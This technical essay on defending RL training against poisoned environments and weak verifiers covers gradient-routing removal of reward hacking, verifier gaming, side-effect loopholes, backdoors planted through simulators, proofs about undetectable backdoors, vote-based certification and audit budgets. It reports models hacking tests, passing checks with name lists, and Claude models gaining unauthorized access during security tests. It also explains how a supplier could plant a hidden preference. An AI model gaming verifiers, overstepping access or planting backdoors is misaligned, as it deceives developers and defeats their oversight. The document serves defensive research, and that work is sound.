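The results can also be deceptive. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* cites research by Dubiński and colleagues on emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that a model develops after training on a narrow task. They found that methods which seemed to remove this behavior could leave it hidden behind triggers in the context. A developer who repairs a model this way therefore has more reason to doubt a clean test result than one who returns to a checkpoint from before the poison.

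### Confining suspect updates to removable parameters

Before training starts, developers can also prepare to remove unintended behaviors later. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, GRAFT, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They tested it on reward hacking, where the policy finds the exploits itself, not on poisoning.

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two sets of new parameters, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. During training, a monitor checks each rollout for exploits. The update changes both adapters unless the monitor flags the rollout, in which case it changes only the forget adapter, at double strength. After training, the developer switches the forget adapter off.

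Suppose a group of eight rollouts has two honest successes, two flagged exploits and four failures, and the verifier gives all four apparent successes a reward of 1. GRAFT subtracts the mean reward of the six unflagged rollouts (2/6, or 0.33) from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of all eight rewards (0.5). The honest successes get an advantage of +1.33 and the failures get −0.67. The exploits also get +1.33, but their advantage affects only the forget adapter.

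The monitor never lowers a reward in this basic version, so the policy gains nothing by hiding from it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalties can give the policy an incentive to hide, so a monitor that works early in training may miss exploits the policy learns later.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, the number puzzle Li and colleagues also used to test their audits. The model could cheat by replacing the test, removing a rule from the test or changing the problem. The monitor detected only replaced tests. When the researchers penalized flagged rollouts, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26 percent of its attempts. With GRAFT, it replaced the test in up to 38 percent of attempts during training, but exploits of all kinds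 fell to nearly zero once the researchers switched off the forget adapter. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, its success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers updated both adapters on every rollout and then removed one, the model still cheated in about 22 percent of attempts.

The undetected exploits probably did not spread partly because the model already earned full reward from the one the monitor could detect, so other exploits offered little advantage. Ward and colleagues note that this cannot explain their results in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from a fixed set of examples. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on coding attempts, half of which contained exploits, and labeled only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the fine-tuned model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 test tasks, compared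 with about 30 percent before fine-tuning, though this result comes from a single training run.

GRAFT can also remove useful skills, because unflagged rollouts train both adapters and some of those skills may end up in the forget adapter. To protect performance, the researchers also trained the model with that adapter switched off. They did this on separate programming problems without a loophole in the main experiment, and on a random 1 percent of the unlabeled examples in the fine-tuning experiment. In six small tests with a 135-million-parameter model, they used the same tasks as before but penalized the exploits that the monitor flagged. Without this extra training, task performance fell to near zero in two of the six tests and below the starting model's in another. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and simple rule-based monitors.

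A developer could adapt the method to poison by using the manifest instead of a monitor to flag every rollout from a new supplier. If the supplier proved dishonest, the developer could switch off the forget adapter without repeating any steps. But this would also remove whatever the supplier's honest tasks had taught. The planted behavior could also spread to rollouts on other suppliers' tasks, and those would train the retain adapter. Nobody has tested this use of GRAFT, and it would not remove poison from a supplier the developer already trusted. A rollback can still remove that poison if the developer has kept the records and a clean checkpoint.

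## What if the poison satisfies every verifier?

Somebody has to notice the poison before a rollback is possible, and that is hardest when every rewarded response is correct. Most tasks have many correct answers. An attacker can choose tasks so that the correct answers most likely to earn reward also share a property the developer does not want. The verifiers make no mistakes in this case, so adding more verifiers built from the same specification does not help.

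Studies of accidental flaws show that poison could satisfy real verifiers. Researchers have also deliberately planted backdoors in game-playing and robot-control agents without changing any rewards, but nobody has shown the complete attack on a language model. Theory does not imply that such poison is impossible to detect, because the strongest impossibility results assume that the attacker trains the model. But theory doesn't provide a practical detector, so developers also need measures that limit what any one supplier can teach the model.

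### When verifiers accept more than the developer wants

Let *C* be the set of responses that meet a task's specification, and *W* the smaller set that the developer wants. If several verifiers implement the specification perfectly, each accepts exactly *C*. They therefore agree on every response, and they all accept the responses in *C* that are not in *W*, which is a common-mode failure even though no verifier is faulty.

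Suppose a supplier sells tasks that ask the model to write a program that summarizes a table, and the specification requires only a correct summary. The supplier wants the model to favor software library A, but the developer wants it to choose libraries on their merits. A program can be correct whether it uses A or its rival B, so the tests accept either.

That alone doesn't teach a preference, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward. The supplier also has to make attempts with A succeed more often, for example by choosing tasks that suit A. Suppose four of eight rollouts use A and three of them pass, while the other four use B and one passes. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the average advantage is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The update therefore makes A more likely, even though every reward is correct.

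A monitor could detect that using tool A tends to earn reward, but an unpoisoned set of tasks for which A is the better tool would produce the same pattern. The harm comes later, if the model also uses A where tool B would be better.

### Listing answers instead of learning the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with an accidental gap between *C* and *W*. Models received descriptions of trains, some labeled eastbound and some westbound, and were asked for a logical rule that explained the labels. A good answer might be that eastbound trains carry a red car. The verifier applied the model's answer to the same trains and compared the labels, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. Some models did this openly, and others disguised the list as a rule about the names of individual cars.

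To detect these lists, the researchers renamed every train and car in each task, kept all the other facts the same, and tested the model's original answer on the renamed version. A real rule still works because it does not depend on names, but a list fails.

The table shows the results on the 250 hardest tasks. The last column is the sum of the first two, which is the score the original verifier would have reported.

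| Model | Found a real rule | Passed with a list | Apparent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-5 nano would have ranked first among these four models under the original verifier. Models that the researchers believed had not gone through RLVR never passed with a list, although the researchers had to guess how OpenAI's models were trained. Among the open Olmo models, whose training is better documented, Olmo-3 32B produced no lists in 1,000 tasks, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had longer RLVR training, produced 13.

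Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier. With the original verifier, scores on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250, then diverged, ending about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covered one kind of puzzle and one small model.

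Renaming the table's columns works here because a list depends on their names. It would not expose the preference for library A, because a program that uses A would still be correct. An equivalent version of a task reveals an unwanted property only if responses with that property fail on it.

### Side effects that the verifier ignores

An agent can also do exactly what the task asks and then do something else. In software engineering, the postcondition specifies the requested changes, and the frame condition requires everything else to stay the same. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tests whether two benchmarks check both conditions. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated everyday apps, and in WorkArena they fill in forms and order items in business software. Abrich edited correct runs by hand and inspected the saved data separately to see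 what each edit had changed.

The verifiers rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or incorrect work, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted value was already the default. They did worse on unrequested changes. AppWorld accepted a duplicate action in all six tasks built from two templates, one of which involves sending payment requests to coworkers. When WorkArena's verifier ran once, after the agent had submitted the form, it accepted all 36 valid runs that filled in an extra field.

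Three published training methods use the payment tasks and would give full reward to the duplicate. This would neither push the policy toward duplicates nor correct them, and agents do make this mistake. Of the 249 archived AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated the same call, though all 29 failed the task.

Abrich repaired the AppWorld tests by adding a check on the number of new records. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted all 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. One of those runs had started playing music without being asked, which the repaired tests missed because the count detects only the side effect it was written to catch.

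A broader fix is to compare the whole final state with the expected one, as the benchmark τ-bench does. The developer then has to allow for data that legitimately varies, such as timestamps, and for tasks with several valid outcomes. Each allowance could let an unwanted change pass the check.

The evidence of those changes must also still be there when the verifier runs. WorkArena had a script to detect extra fields, but it stored its warning in the web page, and submitting the form usually erased the warning. A version that stored the warning elsewhere rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

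These flaws were accidental, and Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the counts do not show how common such flaws are. Abrich did not train a policy to see whether it would learn to exploit them. Comparing final states also cannot expose a preference for library A, because using A is part of how the model makes the requested change.

### Backdoors that need no reward tampering

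In classical reinforcement learning, researchers have planted backdoors through the environment alone. The attacker in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* supplies a simulator, and the developer's own code computes the rewards. When the trigger appears, the simulator produces worse results for every action except the one the attacker chose. The rewards correctly reflect those results, so the agent learns to take the attacker's action when it sees the trigger.

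The paper proves that the best policy in the altered simulator takes the attacker's action when it sees the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. The proof assumes that acting at random is worse than acting sensibly, which is true of nearly every useful task. In three simulated robot tasks with the trigger in 1 percent of steps, agents took the attacker's action on 92.4 to 98.5 percent of triggered inputs. In four Atari games with the trigger in 0.3 percent of steps, they did so on 97.6 to 99.9 percent. Without the trigger, the agents performed about as well as clean agents. The backdoors also worked on two physical robots.

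The attacker in *Fox in the Henhouse* has even less control and supplies only an opponent for the agent to practice against. The opponent makes legal moves, sees only what an ordinary player would see, and lets the agent do better after the agent responds to the trigger as the attacker wants. Triggering the resulting backdoor could cut the agent's total reward by more than 80 percent.

Part of this applies to language models. An agent that uses tools learns from how its environment responds, and a supplier may control the tool replies, web pages and simulated users. But the classical agents chose among a few game moves or motor commands, so they could easily discover the attacker's action by chance. A language model chooses among an enormous number of texts, and training cannot reinforce a behavior that never appears. GRPO also assigns a single advantage to the whole rollout, which makes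 it harder to learn which action led to success.

However, because language models can follow instructions, the task text can prompt a behavior that the model would rarely try otherwise. Guo and colleagues' backdoor relied on such prompting, but its reward depended on the behavior. The rewards in Zhang's experiment were correct, but they only amplified a habit that fine-tuning had planted. An attack that combines task text with correct rewards is therefore plausible but untested.

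The simulator study found no existing defense that directly applied. It recommends simulators whose code the developer can read, but warns that an attacker could disguise malicious changes as domain randomization. This is the common practice of varying a simulator so that agents learn to cope with the real world.

### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, but the proofs assume the attacker has powers that an environment supplier lacks. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the attacker trains the model for a customer. In one construction, the model checks each input for a valid digital signature and changes its answer if it finds one. A customer who can only query the model cannot find an input that reveals the backdoor without forging a signature, which cryptographers assume is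 infeasible.

Another construction resists detection even by a customer who can inspect the model's parameters and training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers it uses. Detecting the tampering would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof covers only simple models built on random features, not modern language models.

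*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result, in which backdoored and clean models are so statistically similar that even unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. The backdoor lets the trainer alter any input substantially while barely changing the model's output. The proof requires the network's first layer to be random, fixed and compressing, its later layers to neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and its inputs to be whole numbers within a limited range. Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions, and the attacker again has to control the randomness used to build the network.

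A supplier of environments usually controls neither the training randomness nor the model's parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suggest that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on attackers. If an attacker plants a backdoor by labeling training examples according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, the training procedure must be able to learn that rule from the labels. A defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker cannot plant the backdoor this way.

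Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on one number in a list of 16, the backdoored models applied it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers in a way that is hard to learn, both sets of models did no better than chance.

This result helps only defenders who have representative examples of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor. A developer has the supplier's tasks, but may not know which ones contain the trigger or what behavior to look for. The proof also covers fixed datasets, whereas a training environment can react to what the policy does. The result therefore rules out one way of making poison cryptographically hard to find, but does not show that a developer can find it in an RLVR environment.

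### When false rewards cannot change the policy

Some environments resist reward poisoning even if the learner has no special defense. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for this in linear Markov decision processes, where an agent acts over a fixed number of steps. Both the reward and the chance of reaching each next state are weighted sums of features of the current state and action. The attacker sees every true reward and can change it. The attacker's goal is to make the agent follow a chosen policy in nearly every episode, while the total size of the changes grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

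The test looks for a false reward function that satisfies three conditions:

- In every state that the attacker's policy visits, its action beats every other action by at least a margin *ε*.
- The rewards for the attacker's chosen actions stay the same, so the attack costs nothing once the agent complies.
- The weights in the reward function stay within a fixed limit.

The attack is possible exactly when the largest achievable *ε* is above zero. For example, the attacker can't make one action look better than another if the two have identical features, because any function of this kind gives them the same reward and the same consequences.

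The researchers tried the test on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. The attack succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of cases where the test predicted it would, and failed in 88 to 95 percent of cases where the test predicted robustness. The researchers warn that a prediction for the approximation may not hold for the original task.

No one has found a set of features that makes this test usable for language-model training. The test also applies only to attackers who alter rewards, and the supplier who favors library A doesn't need to alter them.

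### Splitting the data and voting

A developer can sometimes prove that a limited amount of poison cannot change a model's output. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts. It divides the recordings into separate parts, trains one policy on each part, and lets the policies vote on every action. A poisoned recording can affect only the policy trained on its part, so *K* poisoned recordings can change at most *K* votes.

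Each changed vote can take one vote from the leading action and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The result is therefore safe if:

votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2*K* + 1

If 70 of 100 policies choose one action and 20 choose another, the lead is 50, so no set of 24 poisoned recordings could change the outcome. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to identify the poison or assume that the training data is clean.

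*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to language models. It distinguishes between preventing any change to an output and preventing a particular harmful output, which is often easier. Suppose the votes for the next word are 60 for one option, 30 for another and 10 for a harmful one. Changing 15 votes is enough to tie the second option with the first, but it takes 25 to tie the harmful one with the first.

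Defenses that split the training data and take a vote could guarantee that an agent's tool calls stay valid when up to 0.5 percent of the data is changed. In practical backdoor tests, they cut the attack's success rate from 40–48 percent to below 6 percent. These results come from supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, not RLVR.

In principle, the method could also work for RLVR if the developer divided environments by supplier. Each policy would generate rollouts only in its own environments, so a dishonest supplier could change at most one vote, however many tasks it poisoned. If nine policies voted seven to two, the result would withstand two dishonest suppliers. In the library example, the policy that learned to favor A would be outvoted whenever most of the others preferred B.

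This requires a clean starting model, suppliers who are not colluding, and training runs that share no data. Each policy also needs enough tasks to learn the same skills on its own. Voting works better for short choices, such as which tool to call, than for long answers, which rarely match word for word. Nobody has tested this arrangement in RLVR.

### Limiting what one supplier can teach

A simpler precaution is to train one model but cap each supplier's share of the tasks. The cap has to apply to each skill as well as to the whole dataset, because a supplier with 1 percent of all tasks might provide every task about tables. It should also limit the number of tasks from each supplier, not just the percentage. One percent of a 10,000-task dataset is 100 tasks, half as many as Guo and colleagues used for their backdoor, but 1 percent of a million is 10,000. Nobody knows what limit would be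 low enough, and the attacks on game-playing agents succeeded with triggers in only 0.3 percent of steps.

Counting tasks can also understate a supplier's influence. In GRPO, the mean absolute advantage is 1 for a group in which half the rollouts succeed, 0.66 if one in eight succeeds, and zero if all succeed. A supplier whose tasks often produce mixed results therefore has more influence than one whose tasks the policy has already mastered. A cap on the total absolute advantage from each supplier would account for this.

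Using several suppliers for each skill dilutes a planted preference. If five suppliers provide equal numbers of table tasks and only one favors library A, the average advantage of using A falls from +0.5 to +0.1, provided the other four suppliers' tasks favor neither library. The preference can still grow over a long run because neutral tasks don't counteract it. Tasks that suit library B would, and the developer can commission tasks that suit different tools without suspecting a preference for any particular one. Having several suppliers also makes it easier to drop one without losing the skill.

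The developer can also train on random variants of each task, with different names, wording, file layouts or available tools. In the original group of eight rollouts, three of the four attempts with library A passed and one of the four with library B did. If a variant removes A, all four attempts with A fail, and their average advantage is −0.38. If it removes B, the average for A rises to +0.77. Removing one of the two libraries at random therefore lowers A's average advantage from +0.50 on the original task to about +0.20, which weakens the preference for A but doesn't eliminate it. The policy may also learn to check which libraries are available and still choose A whenever it can.

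Rewording a task can remove a trigger that depends on an exact phrase, but it may preserve one that depends on meaning, such as any mention of a particular person. The developer should create the reworded versions independently, since a supplier could use its own randomization to hide poison. The developer should also check that each version's reference answer is still correct.

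## What do these defenses cost, and how should a limited budget be spent?

Model fees are a small part of the cost of these defenses. Attacking the verifiers of 50,000 tasks would cost about $15,000, but paying engineers to review a fifth of those tasks would cost about $2 million. Testing every task is the cheapest way to find accidental faults. If the threat is a deliberate attacker, more of the budget should go to random audits and careful reading of the scoring code, because an attacker can design poison that passes the tests. All of the measured prices come from work on accidental faults, and nobody has published the cost of defending a training run against a malicious supplier.

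### Measured prices

Several of the cost figures come from repairs to benchmarks, which have the same kinds of fault as training environments. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), 23 engineers helped repair a set of 731 coding tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), a model checked each task for faults without running it, and in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models audited a set of 50 complex tasks. Two other cost figures come from training runs. In *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small model rechecked answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and Huang and colleagues did the same with a model that reasons before giving its verdict.

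| Work | Measured cost | What the figure leaves out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 49 coding tasks and compare passing patches with the reference | $14.36 in model fees (29 cents a task) | A few hours of computing time, human review | Rajan |
| Write repair tests for 11 tasks and run them on the reference | $3.60 in model fees | Running the new tests on the exploits | Rajan |
| Compare one recorded patch with the reference | 0.65 to 5.5 cents | Computing time, human review | Rajan |
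| Have one model read a task | 40 to 80 cents | Running the task, human review | *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* |
| Have five models audit a task | Under 30 cents | Expert review of the findings | *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* |
| Harden one task's verifier through repeated attacks and repairs | $1.45 to $4.42 | Machines, preparation, some judging and review calls | *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* |
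| Repair or retire 480 coding tasks | 404 engineer-hours | Wages, model fees | Dan and colleagues |
| Recheck rejected answers with a small model | 6% more time per training step | Building the small model, checking accepted answers | Xu and colleagues |
| Recheck rejected answers with a reasoning model | 25.7% more training time | Checking accepted answers | Huang and colleagues |

The $3.60 spent on repairs produced two working repairs, at $1.80 each. Eight of the 11 tasks were actually hackable. A model judge rated five of those as repaired, but execution confirmed only two. A bug contributed to the failures by aiming most of the new tests at the wrong version of the exploit. Gupta and Joshi quote an earlier version of the paper, in which the same $3.60 appeared to have repaired nine of the 11 tasks.

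It is also unclear how many tasks the 404 hours covered. Dan and colleagues link the hours to all 480 tasks in their summary, or about 50 minutes each, but to the 200 tasks flagged by two audits in their account of the method, or about two hours each. Two hours per task is safer for planning, since the engineers had to check each flag against the task's files and cite the evidence.

Both methods recheck only rejected answers. They can recover correct answers that the first verifier wrongly rejected, but they cannot catch a wrong answer that it accepts, so their overheads don't show how much training time a defense against poisoning would add. The overhead also depends heavily on the checking model. When Xu and colleagues let their small model write an analysis before its verdict, training took 53.73 hours instead of 18.71, with similar results.

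In automated hardening on Terminal-Bench, a single round of repair cost 24 cents a task, and attackers who could read the verifier's code still succeeded 83.3 percent of the time. The full loop cost $1.45 a task and reduced their success rate to 63.1 percent. Skipping the checks on repairs raised the cost to $2.08 a task.

### Indirect costs

A stricter verifier can waste training time by rejecting correct answers. Early in one run that Xu and colleagues studied, the rule-based checker found no correct answer in half of the groups of rollouts, compared with 35 percent for two stronger models. The policy therefore learned nothing from about 15 percent of the groups even though they contained correct answers. Rechecking the rejected answers raised the final average score on four math benchmarks by 2.6 to 2.8 points.

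False alarms hold back tasks that the developer has already paid for. In the work by Dan and colleagues, engineers could not confirm a fault in 45 of the 200 flagged tasks. Barber and Denain report that a task costs $200 to $2,000, so each clean task waiting for review ties up at least $200. Discarding every flagged task avoids the wait but throws away the clean ones.

Delay can cost more than the checks. If a training cluster has 1,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, each idle day costs $48,000, more than three times the model fees for attacking all 50,000 tasks. The developer can avoid most of this cost by checking new deliveries while the cluster trains on earlier ones.

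Finding a problem late is also damaging. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It also said it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove environments that encourage misaligned behavior.

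Suppliers may also refuse to show their code, since a buyer who has the scoring code and reference answers could copy much of the product. Invisible Technologies, which sells environments, says exclusive ones sell for four to five times as much as shared ones, but no other customer's audit will find the faults in an exclusive environment. If a supplier insists on secrecy, the developer can ask for a discount to pay for extra checks, though some checks won't work without the code. Hardening a verifier without letting the attacking model read it cost only 54 cents a task, but gave little protection against attackers who could read it.

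### A budget for 50,000 tasks

Suppose a developer has bought 1,000 environments with 50 tasks each, and one supplier has poisoned 200 of the tasks. The estimates below use these assumptions:

- Engineers cost $100 an hour and need two hours to review a task.
- The execution checks flag a fifth of the tasks, close to the share in which Rajan found a wrong result on an input from the bug report.
- Training makes 96 rollouts per task (eight at a time, in 12 passes through the data, as Xu and colleagues did), or 4.8 million in total.
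- The second verifier is a model judge that costs as much per rollout as Rajan's patch comparisons. It disagrees with the supplier's verifier on 5 percent of rollouts, and an engineer needs ten minutes to settle each case.
- An auditor recognizes half of the poisoned tasks they review.

| Option | Model fees | Cost of full human review | Tasks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution checks on every task | $15,000 | $2 million for 10,000 flagged tasks | All |
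| Random audit of 750 tasks | None | $150,000 | 1.5% |
| Judge on 5% of rollouts | $1,600 to $13,000 | $200,000 for 12,000 disagreements | About 99%, at least once |

The random audit can be done before training starts. It has a 78 percent chance of finding at least one poisoned task, or 95 percent if the auditor recognizes every poisoned task in the sample. The execution checks might find none of the 200 poisoned tasks, because they test for wrong patches that a model is likely to write, not for a secret trigger.

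The judge covers far more tasks because it samples rollouts, and each task has 96 of them. The poisoned tasks would contribute about 960 of the 240,000 sampled rollouts. If the planted behavior appears in a tenth of these and the judge rejects half of those cases, they account for 48 of the 12,000 disagreements. An engineer who reads 500 disagreements at random, for about $8,300, has an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 48. But the behavior has to appear in training first, and any false rewards in the 95 percent of rollouts that the judge doesn't sample remain in place. The judge may also miss the behavior if the final answer is correct.

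These sums are small compared with the price of the environments. At $200 to $2,000 each, the 50,000 tasks cost between $10 million and $100 million, so fees for execution checks add at most 0.15 percent. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a simulated website at about $20,000, and having an engineer spend a day reading its code would add 4 percent. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

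Extra training time could cost more than any of the model fees. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog quoted a rough guess of 10 cents to $1 per long agent rollout, but thought it was too low by a factor of ten or more. At the quoted rate, the whole run would cost $480,000 to $4.8 million, and a 6 percent overhead would add $29,000 to $288,000. However, the 6 percent comes from short math answers, and a quick judge would probably add a smaller share to a long agent task.

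### How checks combine

Suppose three checks miss 40, 50 and 50 percent of faulty tasks. If their misses are independent, all three miss a faulty task with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent. The first check alone removes 60 percent of faulty tasks, while adding the third to the other two raises the share removed only from 80 to 90 percent.

Independence is a strong assumption, since all three checks may depend on the supplier's reference answers. Suppose 30 percent of faults escape all three checks for a reason like this, and the remaining misses are independent. Each check still has the same miss rate when the developer tests it alone:

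| Type of fault | Share that escapes all three checks |
|---|---|
| Accidental, with independent misses | 10% |
| Accidental, with a 30% shared blind spot | 31% |
| Poison designed for the shared blind spot | 100% |

The checks will catch some accidental faults and miss others, but an attacker can design every poisoned task to be one they miss. Adding checks that miss the same tasks will not change the last row. A check that can detect what the others miss, such as solving a sample of tasks without the supplier's answers, can be more useful than several that are better at finding ordinary faults.

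How the developer combines the checks also matters. If two checks independently miss 40 and 50 percent of faults and both examine every task, 20 percent of faults get through. To save money, the developer might send engineers only the tasks that a model has flagged. A fault is then removed only if both checks catch it, so 30 percent of faults (0.6 × 0.5) are removed and 70 percent get through. Some of the engineers' time should therefore go to tasks that the model did not flag.

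### Spending $250,000

For accidental faults, the developer wants to repair as many tasks as possible for the money. If a fifth of tasks are faulty, execution checks cost about $1.50 in fees per fault found. A random human audit costs about $1,000 per fault, even if the engineer catches every fault in the tasks audited.

Random audits are an expensive way to find deliberately poisoned tasks. If 200 of 50,000 tasks are poisoned and an auditor recognizes half of the poisoned tasks they review, each discovery takes 500 reviews on average and costs $100,000, at $200 per review. But one discovery can expose the supplier and lead the developer to all 200 tasks, whereas finding an accidental fault usually fixes one task or one verifier.

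Either plan should start with version records, a rollout log and saved checkpoints, which cost little beyond storage. The table divides the rest of the money, with the highest priority marked 1. It assumes that each environment has one scoring program that takes an hour to read.

| Spending | Accidental faults | Deliberate attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Execution checks on every task | 1: $15,000 | 4: $15,000 |
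| Automated repair of flagged tasks | 2: $15,000 | None |
| Judge on 5% of rollouts, with 500 disagreements reviewed | 3: $21,000 | 3: $21,000 |
| Engineers' review of flagged tasks | 4: $199,000 | None |
| Reading all 1,000 scoring programs | None | 1: $100,000 |
| Random audit of 500 tasks | None | 2: $100,000 |
| Safety tests using text from suppliers' tasks | None | 5: $14,000 |

Automated repair comes early in the first plan because it can handle many tasks without engineers. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, after hardening, 201 of 295 exploitable tasks resisted three fresh attacks by a stronger model, although the attackers could not read the verifier. At that rate, about 3,200 of the 10,000 flagged tasks would remain exploitable. The engineers could review about 1,000 of them, and the developer would have to drop the other 2,200.

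The second plan leaves out automated repair because the repair loop relies on the supplier's reference solution. Reading the scoring code comes first because it can reveal hidden conditions that tests miss. The random audit comes next because it is hard to evade. Auditors should solve the sampled tasks from the text alone, as some of Dan and colleagues' engineers did. With 500 tasks and an auditor who recognizes half of the poison, the chance of finding any is still only 63 percent.

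The execution checks and the judge are in both plans and together cost $36,000, so they are worth buying whichever threat the developer expects. The developer can spend the rest according to the first plan if its suppliers are established. The first plan has little chance of finding a well-hidden trigger, so the second is better for new or anonymous suppliers. Using the second plan with established suppliers would identify the same 10,000 flagged tasks but leave no money to repair or review them, and dropping them all would waste at least $2 million of purchases.
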